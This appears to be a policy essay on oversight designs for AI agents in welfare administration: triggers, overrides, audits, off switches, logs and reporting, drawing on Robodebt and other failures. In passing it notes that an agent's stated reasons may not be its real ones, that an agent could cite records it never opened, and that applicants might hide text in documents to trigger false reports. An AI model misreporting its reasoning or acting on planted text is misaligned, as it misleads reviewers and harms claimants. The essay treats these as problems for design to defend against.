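Fixed code outside the model should check as many escalation triggers as possible. Code can detect that a fortnight has no payslip, or that two totals differ, even if the agent misses it. A person's distress is harder to detect, so the letters should also give a telephone number that reaches a caseworker.

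The trigger for missing evidence would have stopped Robodebt from treating silence as proof of a debt, but it would have been expensive to staff. About 60% of people did not respond in the 2015 pilot. At 20,000 letters a week, the same rate would produce 12,000 escalations a week, which would occupy 320 full-time staff if each took an hour. If employers supplied the missing records in three-quarters of these cases, the remaining 3,000 would occupy 80 staff.

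Managers under pressure to cut costs may want to loosen such a trigger. If they can staff only 1,000 escalations a week, they should open fewer investigations instead. The agency should record every change to a trigger and who approved it, because a small change could remove a safeguard from thousands of cases.

### Overrides that somebody reads

The delegate who receives the cleaner's file needs the authority, evidence and time to override the agent's finding. She should also record her reason for doing so. If 30 of 40 overrides in a month have the same reason, such as employers giving the wrong starting dates, the agent's instructions are probably faulty.

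In Australian aged care, letting assessors override the funding level would have helped people whose assessors could see it was too low. The reasons assessors gave for overrides might also have alerted the health department to the problem with motor neurone disease before patients' groups had to campaign about it. Overrides would make decisions somewhat less consistent, since one assessor may be more generous than another. A second assessor could approve unusually large changes without slowing routine corrections.

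Recorded reasons are of little use if nobody has to act on them. Managers could also use them to discipline staff who override often. An agency should look into a high override rate before treating it as misconduct, because the person with the most overrides may have the most unusual cases.

### How many cases to audit

Overrides reveal only the errors that a reviewer notices. In a random audit, the agency selects finished cases at random and has someone decide them again without seeing the agent's answer. The Government of Canada recommends having experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand for comparison, which may also help the experts keep their skills.

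Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 0.98, and the chance that 149 are all right is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 0.05. The chance of finding at least one error in 149 cases is therefore

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95.

Auditors need to sample about 3/p cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when a share p of decisions is wrong. If they find no errors in 149 cases, the agency can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 2%. There could still be almost 400 wrong decisions in 20,000 cases.

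The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60%, the share of cases in which they would detect an error falls from 2% to 1.2%, and the chance of finding at least one in 149 cases falls to about 83%. They would need to review 249 cases to bring that chance back to 95%. An agency can estimate the share of errors its auditors miss by giving them test files with known errors.

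Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but grave errors, such as cutting off a suicidal man's income. If 20,000 cases include two such errors, a random sample of 149 has only about a 1.5% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, auditors would have to read roughly 15,500 cases.

In targeted sampling, auditors focus on cases where a grave error is more likely, such as those involving large debts, sudden cuts or people with a recorded illness. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 cases have one of these signs, and each of the two grave errors has an 80% chance of being among them. If the two errors are independent, and auditors read all 400 cases and recognise any grave error they see, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

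A targeted sample can't show the overall error rate, because the agency picks unusual cases for it. It also misses dangers that nobody anticipated. The agency therefore needs a random sample as well.

Software can check every case for some kinds of error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a fault that put 88 job seekers into the Penalty Zone before they had completed the required assessment. The fault dated from July 2018, but the department in charge, DEWR, did not identify it until May 2024. A search for people who had entered the zone without a completed assessment would have found these job seekers.

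Auditors also need to start from the legislation, as the Ombudsman's guidance advises. If they had compared the automatic jobseeker cancellations only with DEWR's business rules, they would have found nothing wrong.

Robodebt shows the limits of auditing. Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, so checking two random cases would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing an error. But an audit might not have stopped the department, which kept averaging incomes for more than two years after a tribunal ruled the practice unlawful.

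### Starting with a comparison group

An audit can show that an agent makes mistakes, but not whether caseworkers would have made fewer. To find out, the agency can introduce the agent in stages and randomly assign cases to the agent or to caseworkers. Independent reviewers then examine both sets of cases without knowing which ones the agent handled.

Suppose reviewers check 500 overpayment investigations handled by caseworkers and 500 handled by an AI agent, and find 20 errors by the caseworkers and 40 by the agent. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The agency should also measure how many people in each group stop responding, how long their cases take and how often they lose money they were entitled to. Complaints are a poor substitute for these measurements because people who give up may never complain.

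Such a trial could have tested the aged care tool before it replaced assessors' judgement. Two groups of older people could have received their funding levels in different ways, and reviewers could have visited both groups some months later. The trial would have delayed the national launch and required the department to run two systems for a time. A trial would have been less useful for jobseeker penalties, because the error arose when the law changed and the software stayed the same.

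A staged launch does little good if the agency doesn't wait for the results of one stage before starting the next. Indiana introduced its IBM call centres in stages, but the second stage came only five months after the first. An agency should decide before it starts which results would make it stop, and publish those criteria so that managers cannot easily change them afterwards.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

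The Government of Canada wants every agent to have an off switch outside the agent's own system. It also recommends pausing an agent when the official accountable for it leaves, unless someone else formally takes over. Building the switch is probably easier than getting someone to use it. The person who controls the switch should not also be responsible for meeting a savings target.

Whoever stops an agent also has to know what happens to the people whose cases it was handling. Job seekers keep their money when an agency stops automatic cancellations, but they could be left with none if it stops automatic payments. An agency that uses an agent to pay benefits therefore needs a simpler system that can keep existing payments going when the agent is stopped.

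DEWR took almost ten months to pause the jobseeker cancellations after its outside lawyers raised the problem. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months they continued under the new law, an immediate pause would have prevented more than a third of them. But it would also have meant paying some people whose benefits a delegate could lawfully have cancelled.

The agency then has to correct the cases already decided. If each file records which version of the model and instructions the agent used, staff can list every case a fault affected. After the tribunal rejected averaging in March 2017, the department could have used such a list to suspend recovery of all the other averaged debts, recalculate them where it had proper evidence, and refund the rest.

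The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that DEWR and Services Australia plan for large-scale repayment as well as case-by-case review. DEWR reviewed each cancelled payment separately, and The Point reports that about a year and a half after the pause, it had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80. Paying everyone at once would have given money to some people who might have lost their benefits anyway, but that seems reasonable when the agency made the mistake and the amounts averaged about four weeks' income.

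Repairs need testing too. DEWR fixed two faults that had kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone too long, but the fixes caused a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The Digital Transformation Agency wants agencies to be able to restore the last safe state of a system, but some harm, such as an eviction, can't be undone by restoring the system or refunding money. Agents should not act alone where they could cause such harm, however good the recovery plan is.

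### Records, and reports that someone must answer

An agency can correct its cases only if it knows what the agent did. Under the Canadian guide, a log that the agent cannot change records its actions, including the tools it used, the time and the result. The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests recording the agent's step-by-step reasoning. This may help reviewers find a mistake, but an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the list of records it opened is better evidence. If the agent cites a payslip it never opened, the reviewer knows something is wrong.

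Caseworkers and technical staff need different views of these records. Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing oversight tools to reflect this, with caseworkers' displays using the terms they use at work. In the cleaner's case, a delegate needs to see wages beside the relevant fortnights, while an engineer may need to see why a request to the payroll database failed. Schmitz and colleagues also warn against assuming that a log is complete, because many agencies still do part of their work on paper or in old systems.

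The agency should also publish the agent's instructions and escalation rules. Publication would have exposed Robodebt's averaging to outside lawyers from the start and let doctors examine the aged care formula before launch. Some applicants would use the instructions to cheat, so the agency may need to show specific fraud checks only to an independent auditor. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in *Automated decision making* (2025), expects legislation to require reporting on how an automated system operates, which would help outsiders check whether the system follows the published rules.

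Even a published rule can have effects that aren't obvious from its wording. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone recorded as unemployed for more than six months, which looks neutral but could exclude women on maternity leave. A caseworker who saw several such refusals might notice the pattern, and so might an agent that could compare files.

Both need to be able to report it to a named official who can pause the process, and each report should get a written answer that addresses the evidence by a set deadline. An outside body such as an ombudsman should be able to read the reports and the answers. Under these rules, managers could not have dismissed Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt by telling her that the system worked as intended. The Dutch benefits office would have had to explain why it wasn't compensating the parents described in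 Sandra Palmen's memo.

In 2021, Services Australia raised a question about the removal of "must" from the jobseeker law. It could not later give the Commonwealth Ombudsman any record of what it had concluded about the effect on automatic cancellations. If the question had stayed open until someone answered it in writing, the agencies might have compared the new wording with the software.

An agent might file thousands of reports about the same fault, so the system should group them into one report with the affected cases attached. Applicants might also hide text in their documents to try to provoke false reports. An agent's report should therefore start an inquiry but should not stop anyone's payments by itself. Staff will still need to read the reports, and the arrangement will fail if the official who answers them depends on the programme continuing.

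### The designs against four failures

The table below gives a judgement of what each design would probably have done in the four main cases, assuming the agency acted on what it learned. Limits on software would have done little for Dutch parents, because officials issued the demands for full repayment manually. A reporting channel could have helped in all four cases, since someone raised a relevant concern in each, but only if the person who received the concern had the power to act and was required to respond.

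| Design | Robodebt | Jobseeker penalties | Dutch childcare benefits | Aged care tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited powers | Partly, because staff also used averaging | Probably, if cancelling needed a separate step | No | Yes, if the tool could only recommend a level |
| Granting but not refusing or cutting | Would have stopped automatic debts | Would have stopped automatic cancellations | No | Only if too low a level counted as a refusal |
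| Override with reasons | Little, while managers required averaging | Yes, if delegates knew they had a choice | Little, while officials thought they had no choice | Yes, where an assessor saw the problem |
| Escalation triggers | Yes, when evidence was missing | Partly, for people with known vulnerabilities | Partly, if a small shortfall led to a huge debt | Partly, for conditions on the list |
| Random and targeted audits | Yes, very quickly | Yes, if auditors started from the Act | Only if auditors questioned the strict reading | Yes, if clinicians reassessed people |
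| Staged rollout with a comparison group | Yes | Little | Little | Yes |
| Power to halt and correct all cases | Yes, by March 2017 at the latest | Yes, up to ten months sooner | Yes, once officials or courts accepted the error | Partly, because lost care is hard to restore |
| Logs and published instructions | Yes, by exposing averaging | Yes, by exposing the mismatch with the Act | Partly, by exposing the use of nationality | Yes, by allowing outside tests |
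| Reports that someone must answer | Yes, from early 2016 | Possibly, from April 2021 | Yes, for the parents in the 2017 memo | Yes, when assessors objected |
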